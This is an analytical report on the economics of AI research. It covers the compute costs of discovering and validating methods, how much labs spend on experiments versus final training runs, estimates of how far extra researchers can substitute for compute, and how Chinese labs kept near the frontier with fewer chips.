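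Showing that the idea works takes more compute, but often not much. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the original paper for each. A simpler normalisation step took 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about three times as many as the transformer. FlashAttention, which computes the same result faster on a GPU, took 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. They rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads the training of one model across many chips, took almost no operations, but its developers needed a cluster several times as powerful as eight H100s, the Nvidia chips on which companies trained many 2024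 models.

Barnett's compute totals leave out experiments that failed before publication, and most leave out later work to confirm that a method holds up in larger models. They also exclude unpublished discoveries at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The compute required rises steeply when researchers have to show that an idea works at scale. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, published an unusually complete account of such a test for reinforcement learning. They first tried individual changes on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each. They combined the best changes into a single recipe, ScaleRL, and then removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they ran the full recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on recent Nvidia chips, which would cost $1.2 million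 to $2 million at $3 to $5 an hour.

At the same rates, a first test of each of Patel's 50 ideas would cost at most $1 million, which SSI could easily afford. A test at the size of a frontier model would cost far more. Dylan Patel said in August 2026, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. He puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year, so a run of that size would cost roughly $330 million to $500 million. Six to nine such runs would have used up SSI's original $3 billion. A company that has to train a new flagship model anyway can include a promising idea in it at little extra cost, though the idea might spoil the run.

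### How researchers extrapolate from small experiments

Since hardly anyone can afford to test every idea at full size, researchers run small experiments and extend the results. For pre-training they use the scaling laws described earlier. Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because performance is usually the share of problems that a model solves, which cannot go above 100%. Khatri and colleagues use

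R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

where R(C) is the share solved after compute C, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. To estimate these numbers, the team held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times at regular intervals.

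A small experiment can mislead because a method with a low ceiling may approach that ceiling quickly. In a hypothetical example, two methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 61% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 30% |
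| 4,000 | 44% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 60% |

A researcher who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours and chose the higher-scoring method would pick the wrong one, but fitting the curve to both runs might lead to the right choice if the measurements were precise enough to show the different ceilings.

Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in real methods, some of which led on a small budget but fell behind on a large one. Several popular techniques, such as changing the order of the training problems, mainly affected how fast a model improved and hardly moved the ceiling. By contrast, calculating the last layer of the network with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other changes looked acceptable at first but made training unstable in longer runs, which a curve fitted to the early part of a run would not have predicted.

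For stable recipes, the predictions were good. The team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the results over the next 50,000 followed it closely. But this extended the curve to only twice the compute, and a test on a larger model extended it about threefold. Going from a first test of 4,000 GPU-hours to a run of 100,000 means extending it 25-fold. Each curve also describes one model trained on one set of problems, so a company that moves to a bigger model has to fit a new curve.

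Extrapolation has also failed in pre-training, where OpenAI based its 2020 advice about model size on small experiments. Small tests undervalue improvements whose benefit grows with scale, so a company that can't run larger tests may discard an idea it should have kept.

Sutskever replies that a company doing something really different does not need the maximum scale to prove it. This is reasonable, because a large effect is visible in a small experiment, while a company looking for a gain of a few per cent has to run bigger tests, or more of them, to separate it from noise. But his own example of the 1990s weakens his argument, because the good ideas of that time showed a convincing effect only above a certain scale. He believes that computers are now large enough to demonstrate the next idea, but he cannot know that until somebody has found it.

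ScaleRL shows how companies can share the work of finding and proving ideas. Khatri and colleagues invented no new component for it. The precision change and the training objective they preferred came largely from MiniMax, a Chinese company with a small fraction of Meta's compute. MiniMax introduced them in its own model, and researchers at Meta compared them with the alternatives at greater scale.

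### What companies spend

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI rests on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and, with training compute added, $5 billion for research and development. The figures for the last quarter were projections.

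Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all the models together is about $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion. Even $1.2 billion would have been less than a quarter of the total, so final runs almost certainly accounted for a minority of it, though the exact share is uncertain.

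The other nine tenths, often described as experiments, also include basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI trained but never released. Everything except final runs came to about $4.5 billion in 2024, so Dwarkesh Patel's figure of $5 billion to $6 billion a year was a little high for that year. If the same proportion held in 2025, his figure was too low for 2025.

Denain and Wu made the same calculation for MiniMax and another Chinese company, Z.ai, both of which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) instead gives a direct count of the GPU-hours used for the open OLMo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

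| Developer | Research and development compute | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| OLMo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | 82.2% |

MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure omits research on hardware it owns, so its share for final runs may be lower than the table shows. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while researchers wait, fix errors or restart failed jobs, so they probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

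Development, meaning failed runs, ablations and searches for good settings, took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in OLMo 3's pre-training. It took 91 to 93% in reinforcement learning and 97.5% in choosing the data mixture for a middle stage of training. These figures exclude the generation of synthetic data. In an earlier study of the laboratory's models, development took only about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages in modern training, since each has its own choices to test.

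Dylan Patel says that the leading companies in 2026 use 50% of their compute for research, 10% for development and 40% for inference. By "development" he means training the model, and by "research" he means testing new designs, data mixtures and settings, so his terms do not match those of Morrison and colleagues. Research takes 83% of the compute that is not used for inference. Patel did not explain in the interview how he got these figures, but they agree well with the measured split. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If Patel's split applies, about $25 billion of that is for research, more than three times what SSI has raised in total.

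### Are the experiments necessary?

A company may use 80 or 90% of its research and development compute on experiments because it would otherwise fall behind, or because it has the compute and can think of experiments to run.

OpenAI's budget was about 35 times MiniMax's, yet both companies spent most of their budgets on something other than final training runs. If finding out what works took a fixed number of experiments of a fixed size, the share spent outside final runs should have been much lower at OpenAI. Perhaps larger models need larger experiments. The ratios are also consistent with companies simply experimenting with whatever compute they have left.

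Part of Dylan Patel's account supports the idea of leftover compute. Anthropic had around two gigawatts when it trained Mythos, and he thinks it could use only about a tenth of that for the run, because coordinating so many chips is hard, especially across several sites. The rest was available for other uses, but one of those was serving customers, and he estimates that a megawatt could bring Anthropic as much as $50 million in revenue. A company that gives up that much revenue to run experiments must at least believe the experiments are worth more. The Allen Institute, which has no comparable revenue and good reason to economise, also spent over 80% on development.

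Barnett asked which innovations in his catalogue would have been possible if a regulator had limited every project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. About half would have stayed within either limit with the experiments their inventors actually ran, and some of the others might have if their inventors had used compute more sparingly. He concludes that limits on compute, including American export controls on chips, are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods much. His evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because he counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 1% or 90% of the compute, and leaves out the failures and large-scale checks that take up most of the budget in the OLMo 3 accounts.

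The field may also need experiments that some companies can skip. A follower can read papers, hear rumours, train on a leader's outputs or learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits that expectation. Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds. Cunningham and colleagues list how laboratories divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in the economics of AI.

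The compute used to develop a new idea is growing. Barnett found that among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the computation a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. If that continues, the median for these innovations will reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2028, about 25,000 times the total for the transformer paper. At the prices Denain and Wu use, that is $1 million to $6 million of compute for one published idea. Any frontier company could pay that many times over, but few university groups could.

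## Can more researchers make up for less compute?

University groups that cannot pay for large experiments, and companies with far fewer chips than their rivals, may still have talented researchers. These researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas before testing them, and learning more from small runs. But a promising idea eventually has to be tried in a large model, and extra staff cannot replace the compute needed for training.

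### A production function for ideas

Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for research on AI methods:

Ȧ = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of a company's methods, and Ȧ is how fast A improves. K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and F combines the two into a single amount of research effort. The constant θ only sets the scale.

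The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. The percentage growth rate of A is Ȧ/A = θA<sup>φ−1</sup>F<sup>λ</sup>. If φ is below 1, the same effort brings smaller percentage gains as methods improve. With φ = 0.5, a company whose methods have become four times as good will improve them at half the earlier percentage rate with the same effort.

The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of progress. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory can double its output by doubling all its inputs, but two teams that do the same research make only one discovery between them.

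Neither exponent affects how many people it takes to replace a given amount of compute, because two combinations of K and L that give the same F also give the same progress from the same starting point. This is true only because λ applies to the whole effort. If people duplicate each other's work more than machines do, replacing compute with people will work less well than the formula implies.

For F, Whitfill and Wu use the standard constant-elasticity form:

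F(K, L) = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, research requires compute and researchers in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing unless compute increases in proportion.

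### How many researchers replace half the compute?

Suppose a company starts with one unit of compute (K) and one unit of labour (L), weighted equally, so that its research effort, F, is 1. It then loses half its compute and wants to keep F at 1 by hiring more researchers. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the formula is F = 1/(½/K + ½/L). With K at one half, the compute term in the denominator is already 1, so F stays below 1 however many researchers the company hires. Other elasticities give very different answers.

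| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers needed with half the compute | Researchers needed with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

At an elasticity of 2.58, the company could give up all its compute and make up for the loss with 3.1 times as many researchers. That cannot be true in a field where testing a method requires training a model. An elasticity this high can at best describe moderate changes.

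If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is below 1, adding researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit. With unlimited researchers and the original compute, effort would at most double if σ is 0.5 and rise about fivefold if σ is 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at a σ of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times. When Forethought published these calculations in 2025, it had to rely on an estimate from manufacturing plants, and it quoted Epoch AI as knowing of "no good estimate" for AI research.

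Replacing compute with researchers may also be possible but unaffordable. With equal weights, the company starts by spending the same on both inputs, say $50 million each. If σ is 1 and it loses nine tenths of its compute, its compute bill falls to $5 million, but its wage bill must rise to $500 million to make up for the loss, even if hiring so many people does not push up salaries.

Three frontier companies each spent more on research and development (R&D) compute than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in half a year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from inference, though this estimate relies on press reports of a projection. All these staff costs include people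 who do no research.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75% of research spending, and they use two thirds as a central figure. With that weight, researchers are a poorer substitute for compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, making up for the loss of half the compute takes 2.4 times as many researchers, and making up for the loss of nine tenths takes 4.5 times as many. If the elasticity is 1, those figures rise to 4 and 100 times. If it is 0.5, no number of researchers can make up for losing a third or more of the compute.

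For small changes, these weights matter much more than the elasticity. At almost any elasticity, a company that loses 1% of its compute needs about 1% more researchers if the weights are equal, and about 2% more if compute has a weight of two thirds. The elasticity becomes important when the gap in compute is large, as it is between a frontier company and a university.

### Inferring the elasticity from spending

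The cleanest way to measure σ would be to give similar teams different amounts of compute and see what they discover. Whitfill and Wu had no such experiment, so they inferred it from what companies bought as prices changed. If a company always chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants to do, then

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of this line is the elasticity. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 2.58, the company will use six times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill will triple relative to its wage bill. At 1, compute per researcher doubles and the ratio of the two bills stays the same. At 0.5, compute per researcher rises by only 41%, and the compute bill shrinks relative to the wage bill.

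They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their tables report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the years they list for each company add up to 25. Staff numbers came from the data firm PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI's database, and the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Some wage data came from financial statements from DeepMind and from OpenAI's early years as a non-profit, and they filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

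Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The fitted elasticity of substitution is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another version of the model, because a test that was convincing for a small model may say little about a much larger one. In this version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

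E = x × K/T

T is the company's training compute, and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the regression must also include training compute, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 with the wider allowance, so the estimate is not statistically different from zero. In this version, extra researchers barely help without more experiments.

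### Why the same data give opposite answers

The same set of purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose that over some years, wages stay the same, the price of an arithmetic operation falls by 90%, frontier models take 1,000 times as much compute to train, and a company buys 400 times as much experimental compute per researcher.

Compute has become ten times cheaper relative to labour, and the company uses 400 times as much per researcher. If raw compute is the input, the elasticity is ln 400/ln 10, or 2.6. If the input is instead an experiment of near-frontier size, each one takes 1,000 times as many operations at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much as before. The company runs 60% fewer of these experiments per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 0.2.

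The raw-compute version assumes that an experiment of a given size is as useful in 2024 as it was in 2014. The near-frontier version assumes that useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Neither assumption fits Barnett's catalogue of innovations, where the compute used to develop an idea grew over time but more slowly than training compute.

A compromise between the two assumptions may not give an elasticity between the two estimates. Suppose that useful experiments in the invented case grew 70-fold. Each then costs seven times as much as before, yet the company runs almost six times as many per researcher. No positive elasticity can explain why it buys more of an input that has become more expensive, so something other than prices must have changed. A likely explanation is that scaling laws and better methods made compute more useful to each researcher, which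 would be a rise in γ in the formula. Whitfill and Wu hold γ constant, so if it actually rose, their method attributes to prices a shift that had another cause.

Whitfill and Wu give a statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have left the elasticity unchanged, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to about zero. The near-frontier version, however, treats x as a constant. Good researchers may learn to get reliable answers from smaller experiments, which raises x, so the model excludes one of the main ways talent could replace compute.

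### Problems with the data

Experimental compute is the least reliable figure. Press reports said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Cheryl Wu also co-wrote a later paper, with Denain, that contradicts this ratio. By that paper's figures, OpenAI spent roughly nine dollars on other research and development compute in 2024 for every dollar of final training, instead of 33 cents.

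If the ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimate is unaffected, because the fitted line moves up or down without changing its slope. A ratio that changed over time would alter the slope. If development took a growing share of compute at frontier companies, as it did at the Allen Institute, the companies' experimental compute per researcher rose faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the estimate of 2.58 is too low.

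The problem is worse for the near-frontier version. If K is always a third of T, then E, one of the two inputs, is the same for every company in every year, and the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but part of this fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

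PitchBook's headcounts include all employees, even those in sales and operations, so the method works only if researchers made up a constant share of staff. That is unlikely for OpenAI, which was a small research non-profit in 2016 and had a very large consumer business by 2024. The model also treats all researchers as equal, so it counts a rise in average pay as a rise in the price of labour, even if the company has hired better people.

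The assumption that companies buy the cheapest mix is also doubtful. Nvidia dominates the market for these chips, and American export controls limit what DeepSeek can buy, so a company may have less compute than it would choose at the market price. Counting only a company's own staff and chips also leaves out outsiders' work. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that came from computer vision research and became part of the transformer.

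Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis in several ways. The table also shows how many researchers it would take to replace nine tenths of the compute under each raw-compute estimate, assuming equal weights.

| Version | Elasticity with raw compute | Researchers needed with a tenth of the compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | 2.5 times | −0.10 |
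| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | 3.7 times | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | 2.5 times | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | 2.6 times | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | 24 times | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to predict pay | 2.77 | 2.4 times | 0.13 |

The results for raw compute vary more than the paper suggests when it calls them qualitatively similar. Pricing compute differently brings the elasticity to 0.89, which makes researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes, and raises the number of researchers needed about tenfold. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with an elasticity of 1. The near-frontier results are more stable, but they all use the same constant E.

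The raw-compute version also fails to account for better methods. If these let a researcher get the same information from fewer operations, the real price of an experiment fell faster than the rental price of chips. Suppose methods in the invented case became 100 times as efficient. Useful compute per researcher then rose 40,000-fold while its price fell to a thousandth of its starting level, which lowers the elasticity from 2.6 to 1.5. Any correction of this kind moves an estimate above 1 closer to 1. The near-frontier version needs no such correction, because better methods increase useful compute equally in experiments and final training, and E depends only on the ratio between them.

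### Evidence from published papers

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses computer vision papers from 2012 to 2021 rather than company accounts. It relates the progress in each paper to the compute used for its model and the ability of its authors. The main analysis pools 136 models, 96 for classifying images and 40 for finding objects in them.

To measure progress, they compared each model's accuracy with that of the baseline models other papers used at the time. They divided the model's accuracy by the baseline's, and the baseline's error rate by the model's, then added the natural logarithms of the two ratios. A rise from 80% to 84% therefore scores 0.05 for accuracy and 0.22 for errors, or 0.27 in total.

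To measure ability, which they call human capital, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and the standing of the journal or conference from the authors' records. The network had to compress all the information about a paper's authors into a single number, which became the estimate of the team's human capital. This number predicted the outcomes four to five times as well as common measures such as earlier citations. Unlike Whitfill and Wu's headcount, it accounts for differences between researchers, but it captures ability only where that ability leads to citations or publication in well-regarded journals and conferences.

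In the pooled results, a 1% increase in compute raises the rate of progress by 0.15 to 0.18%, and a 1% increase in human capital raises it by 0.28 to 0.30%. Doubling compute would therefore speed up progress by 11 to 13%, and doubling human capital by 21 to 23%. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. Besiroglu and colleagues tested that assumption, and their estimates clustered tightly around 1. At that elasticity, a team with half the compute needs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much human capital to make the same progress, and a team with a tenth of the compute needs 3.3 to 3.9 times as much.

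These numbers are more favourable to talent than the equal-weights example, because people have about twice the weight of compute. But human capital has no natural unit, so 1.4 times as much human capital does not mean 1.4 times as many people. The test of the elasticity also relies on an approximation that is most accurate when the true elasticity is close to 1.

A more basic problem is that the study counts only the compute used to train the published model, not the compute used in the failed experiments behind it. A larger network usually makes fewer errors even without a new idea, so part of the estimated benefit of compute comes from scaling. The study is therefore better evidence about what it takes to publish a strong result than about what it takes to discover a method that others will use.

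Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a research group should spend 29 to 44% of its budget on compute. Frontier companies now spend around two thirds. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, were exactly 1 and nothing else had changed, the share would have stayed the same however cheap compute became. The rising share is consistent with an elasticity above 1, but it could also reflect a shift in research from classifying photographs to training large language models, where compute may matter more.

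### What later work adds

No later study has settled the question. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, listed the 2025 paper as the existing evidence and called its findings "inconclusive". They say it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, the point on which the two versions differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but its model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves other uses to future work.

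Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill made a similar proposal in 2025, and suggested testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Randomised trials would avoid the assumption that companies always buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute. They would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

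A survey of this kind would need very precise answers. With equal weights and no duplication, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 47% at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, by 41% at 1 and by 33% at 0.5. Few managers could distinguish between gains this similar. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the elasticities better, since effort would rise to 4.6, 3.2 or 1.8 times its original level. But no manager has seen such an increase with compute held fixed.

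*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that responds to Whitfill and Wu among others, objects to relying on the elasticity alone. The constant-elasticity formula describes how inputs combine at one moment, but discoveries accumulate over time. A team with too few chips this year may find a method that makes each chip more productive next year. The essay suggests putting the formula inside a model in which accumulated ideas make both compute and researchers more effective. This gives researchers another way to make up for scarce compute, provided they can find such methods with the chips they have. These discoveries help a company aiming for the frontier less, because rivals can use them to train larger models and the experiments the company has to run may also need to be larger.

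Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that better ideas and efficiency would probably not be enough for a company to compete at the frontier with a tenth of its rivals' compute. This is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, not an estimate of σ. One of its reasons applies at any elasticity. Companies with the most compute can usually also pay researchers the most, so a company with less compute is unlikely to have more good researchers than its rivals. Even at an elasticity of 1, with equal weights on researchers and compute, it would need ten times as many as they have.

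## What happened to companies that had talent without compute, or compute without talent?

No randomised trials have measured how far researchers can replace compute, so the closest alternative is to compare companies that have had much more of one than of the other. These comparisons can rule out some extreme answers, but they are weak evidence because the companies also differ in money, management and access to other people's work, and because writers mostly pick companies that did surprisingly well or badly.

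### Strong researchers, few chips

The best-known companies with talent but little compute are Chinese. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and employs researchers who mostly trained in China. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and the retail and cloud computing group Alibaba makes Qwen. Dylan Patel estimated in August 2026 that the leading Chinese AI companies had 100 to 200 megawatts of compute each at most, while Anthropic would have more than 5,000 by the end of the year, at least 25 times as much. He made an exception for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which has far more.

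Alibaba is a weaker example of talent without compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years. That is less than the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone, but it is still a large sum. Alibaba has a lot of compute, though its Qwen researchers have to share it with cloud customers.

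Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. In October 2026, DeepSeek's own researchers thought the gap was about three to six months, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, as relayed in Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

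This lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and estimates of the yearly gain from better methods run from about 3 to 10 times for the broader measures. Together, these gains are equivalent to multiplying the leaders' compute by 13.5 to 45 each year. At those rates, a Chinese company that knew all of Anthropic's methods and divided its compute in the same way would be 10 to 15 months behind with a twenty-fifth of Anthropic's compute, and 12 to 18 months behind with a fiftieth. The calculation is crude, since it uses megawatts as a proxy for training compute and growth rates from different periods. Dylan Patel says the newest American chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so allowing for chip quality would probably lengthen the predicted lag.

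The size of the final training run explains part of the difference. A Chinese company with 200 megawatts could in principle do a pre-training run as large as the one for Anthropic's Mythos if it stopped its experiments and turned away its customers for two months. Patel says the gap in compute has not mattered much so far partly because such runs are modest in size. But the company could not repeat the experiments that taught Anthropic how to train Mythos. Its researchers would have to choose experiments much better or get the answers from somebody else.

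The gap between released models may also understate the American companies' lead. In the same interview, Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models for safety reasons.

Leaders at Chinese AI companies have said that they need more compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having used less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to the next generation of research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to meet demand. He gave Chinese companies no more than a 20% chance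 of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

Such remarks may be self-serving, since a lack of chips is a more comfortable excuse for being behind than a lack of ideas. But DeepSeek has acted on this view. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a widely shared record of a meeting at which Liang told investors that he would like to spend the company's new money within six months. DeepSeek's first outside funding round was about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), and it was seeking the same amount again. DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, are each building a gigawatt-scale data centre.

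Moonshot has also turned to scale. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has around 3 trillion parameters, and Huxiu describes it as a heavy bet on larger pre-training that corrected the company's earlier reliance on distillation and reinforcement learning. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reported that the release revived doubts about whether American companies needed to spend so much. But Moonshot came close to the frontier after finding a way to train a much bigger model, so K3 is weak evidence that talent can substitute for compute.

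### Other explanations for the small gap

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can give a company much of what a rival learned without the cost of the rival's experiments. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts say this is not the only reason the gap has narrowed. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in September 2026. OpenAI said users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

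The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has campaigned for action against distillation and for tighter chip controls. Better evidence comes from the period after American companies made distillation harder. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers told The Information that the newest GPT and Claude models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.ai then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the project blamed the delay partly on these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's work slowed too, and it began distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

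DeepSeek's researchers thought that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. If they were right, distillation had removed between a third and two thirds of the gap that would otherwise exist. This is an informal guess by people at one company, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on rivals in a private discussion.

Distillation still requires skill. A developer has to choose the questions, discard bad answers and turn the rest into useful training, and many companies with access to the same American models have produced no model comparable to Kimi K3. ByteDance's leaders have reportedly said internally that they do not distil at all, although ByteDance also has much more compute. Distillation shows that Chinese researchers did not work out everything themselves, but it isn't evidence that they lack skill.

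Chinese companies also had more foreign chips than import figures show. Patel says that in 2026 China still relied mostly on smuggled chips, on processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for customers who turned out to be fronts for Huawei, and on memory chips from Samsung. Companies could also get round the restrictions by renting chips. The vast majority of the Nvidia chips Moonshot used were in data centres outside China, and they were vital to training K3. If Patel's figure of 200 megawatts leaves out some of this rented or smuggled hardware, the companies had more compute than his comparison implies.

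Some of the methods were public. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers and releases its models' parameters. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, on DeepSeek-V3, and adapted Muon, an optimiser that the American researcher Keller Jordan had published with collaborators in 2024. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, argues that this open exchange lets China innovate close to the frontier despite severe limits on compute. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models. A company in such a network can use the results of experiments that others ran, so counting only its own chips and researchers makes it look more efficient than it is.

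Companies that share their research have also produced inventions of their own. DeepSeek found a way to compress the data a model stores about earlier tokens, which reduced the memory needed to run large models. Its simplified form of reinforcement learning became a standard starting point for researchers elsewhere. Z.ai says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. This is a company's claim about its own product, but a shortage of chips does give researchers a strong reason to look for ways to save compute that a richer company might ignore.

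### Export controls as a test

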